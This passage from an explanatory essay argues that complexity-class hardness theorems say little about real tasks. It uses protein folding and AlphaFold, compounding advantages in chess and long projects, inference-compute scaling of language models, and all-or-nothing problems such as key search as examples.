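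The hardness theorems are about simplified models of protein folding. In a popular model, the protein chain lies on a grid and each unit either attracts or repels water. The best fold has the most contacts between water-repelling units. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, and another group proved the same for a two-dimensional grid. In October 2021, MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* still listed protein folding among the problems that would become more tractable if P equalled NP.

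By then, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had predicted most of the protein shapes in a 2020 competition about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. In 2022 DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 2 uses what it learned from roughly 170,000 measured structures, without searching through all possible shapes for the one with the lowest energy. It also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, because positions far apart on the chain that tend to mutate together probably touch when the protein is folded.

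Evolved proteins can fold quickly and reliably even if P does not equal NP, because they are a selected sample of all possible amino-acid chains. Most random chains don't fold this way, but a chain that folds differently each time is usually useless to a cell and may harm it, so natural selection favours the chains that do.

Broersma and colleagues hold that nature doesn't effectively solve NP-hard problems. If a protein chain's lowest-energy shape were very hard to find, the chain would probably get stuck in another shape, which is the one biologists would observe. Predicting a protein's actual shape is therefore a different task from finding its lowest-energy shape.

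Some protein structures remained hard to predict. When DeepMind released its predictions for human proteins in 2021, it was confident about only 58% of the amino acids. Many of the others belong to stretches that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 was also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and gave only one shape for proteins that switch between several. It used data from experiments and from evolution to avoid exact quantum chemistry, Naam's main example, which still takes a great deal of computation.

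Protein folding is a strong reason not to infer a limit on a natural task from a hardness theorem about a general model. It is a weaker reason when no process has selected the task for being easy, as with predicting how a random chain will behave.

### When small advantages compound

Even if a stronger agent can handle only slightly larger problems, the consequences may still be significant. Gwern's example is a chess match between Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 and Komodo, a leading program of 2016 with a rating of 3358. The rating formula predicts that Komodo would score 94% of the available points. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

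Chess also suggests how a logarithmic gain can become decisive. Suppose each doubling of a program's computing adds 50 rating points. A million times more computing is about 20 doublings, which would add about 1,000 points. Because the possible lines of play multiply with every move, the stronger program could search only a limited number of moves further ahead, but its predicted score against the original program would be 99.7%.

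Long projects have a similar effect. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 500 steps without an error in 0.7% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in 61%. A small saving can also matter to a business whose profits are small compared with its costs. If a delivery firm has an income of 100 and costs of 97, better routes that cut its costs by 2% raise its profit from 3 to almost 5.

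Small advantages don't always compound, though. A farmer whose planting plan is 1% better gets a harvest about 1% larger, but doesn't drive any rival out of business. If the delivery firm's competitors buy the same software, most of the extra profit disappears. An agent that reinvests its gains in computing still needs exponentially more computing as n grows. If its computing doubles every year, the largest n it can handle rises by one a year when b = 2, and by about 70 a year when b = 1.01.

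In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues that P ≠ NP would limit brains as well as computers, so we can't use it to compare them. To defeat humanity, he says, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us.

Some tasks leave more room to improve on human heuristics than others, and a task's complexity class doesn't show how much. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that computationally hard problems would always leave work for people, and named chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes so far. Gwern replies that these games are hard in exactly the sense Myhrvold meant, and machines had overtaken people at both. By contrast, Helsgaun's and Nagata's work on the world tour, a traveling salesman problem, leaves a stronger agent almost nothing to gain.

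### When more computing gains little

A task's complexity class is still some evidence of how much computation it will take. If an agent knows only that one task is to sort a list and another is to simulate a large group of electrons exactly, it should expect the second to take far more. When a task is easier than its class suggests, there is usually a reason, such as the geometry of a map or the evolutionary history of a protein, but an agent with a new task may not know whether such a reason applies.

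Language models often improve only slowly with extra *inference computing*, the computing they use while working on an answer. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose by roughly the same amount each time inference computing was multiplied by a given factor. If every tenfold increase adds ten percentage points, going from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times more computing.

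If the computing needed grew exponentially with task size, it would produce a line like this. Suppose tasks of size n take b^n steps, and a test has equally many tasks of every size. Each tenfold increase in computing then lets the model solve the same number of additional tasks. But the line describes one model thinking for longer. A better model can solve the same task with much less thought, just as a better algorithm lowers b. The chart is therefore good evidence about what an agent gains from thinking longer, but weak evidence about what it gains from greater ability.

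Approximation doesn't help when an almost correct answer is useless. A proof with one false step doesn't establish its conclusion, and a cipher key with one of its 128 bits wrong won't decrypt the message. A hospital rota that fills 99% of shifts may leave a ward without a doctor, though the manager can usually hire a temporary one.

On an all-or-nothing task, a million times more computing can turn failure into success or make no practical difference. Suppose the only way to find a random key is to try every possibility. An agent that can take 10^18 steps can find a 50-bit key, but one limited to 10^12 steps almost certainly can't. Neither agent has a realistic chance of finding a 128-bit key.
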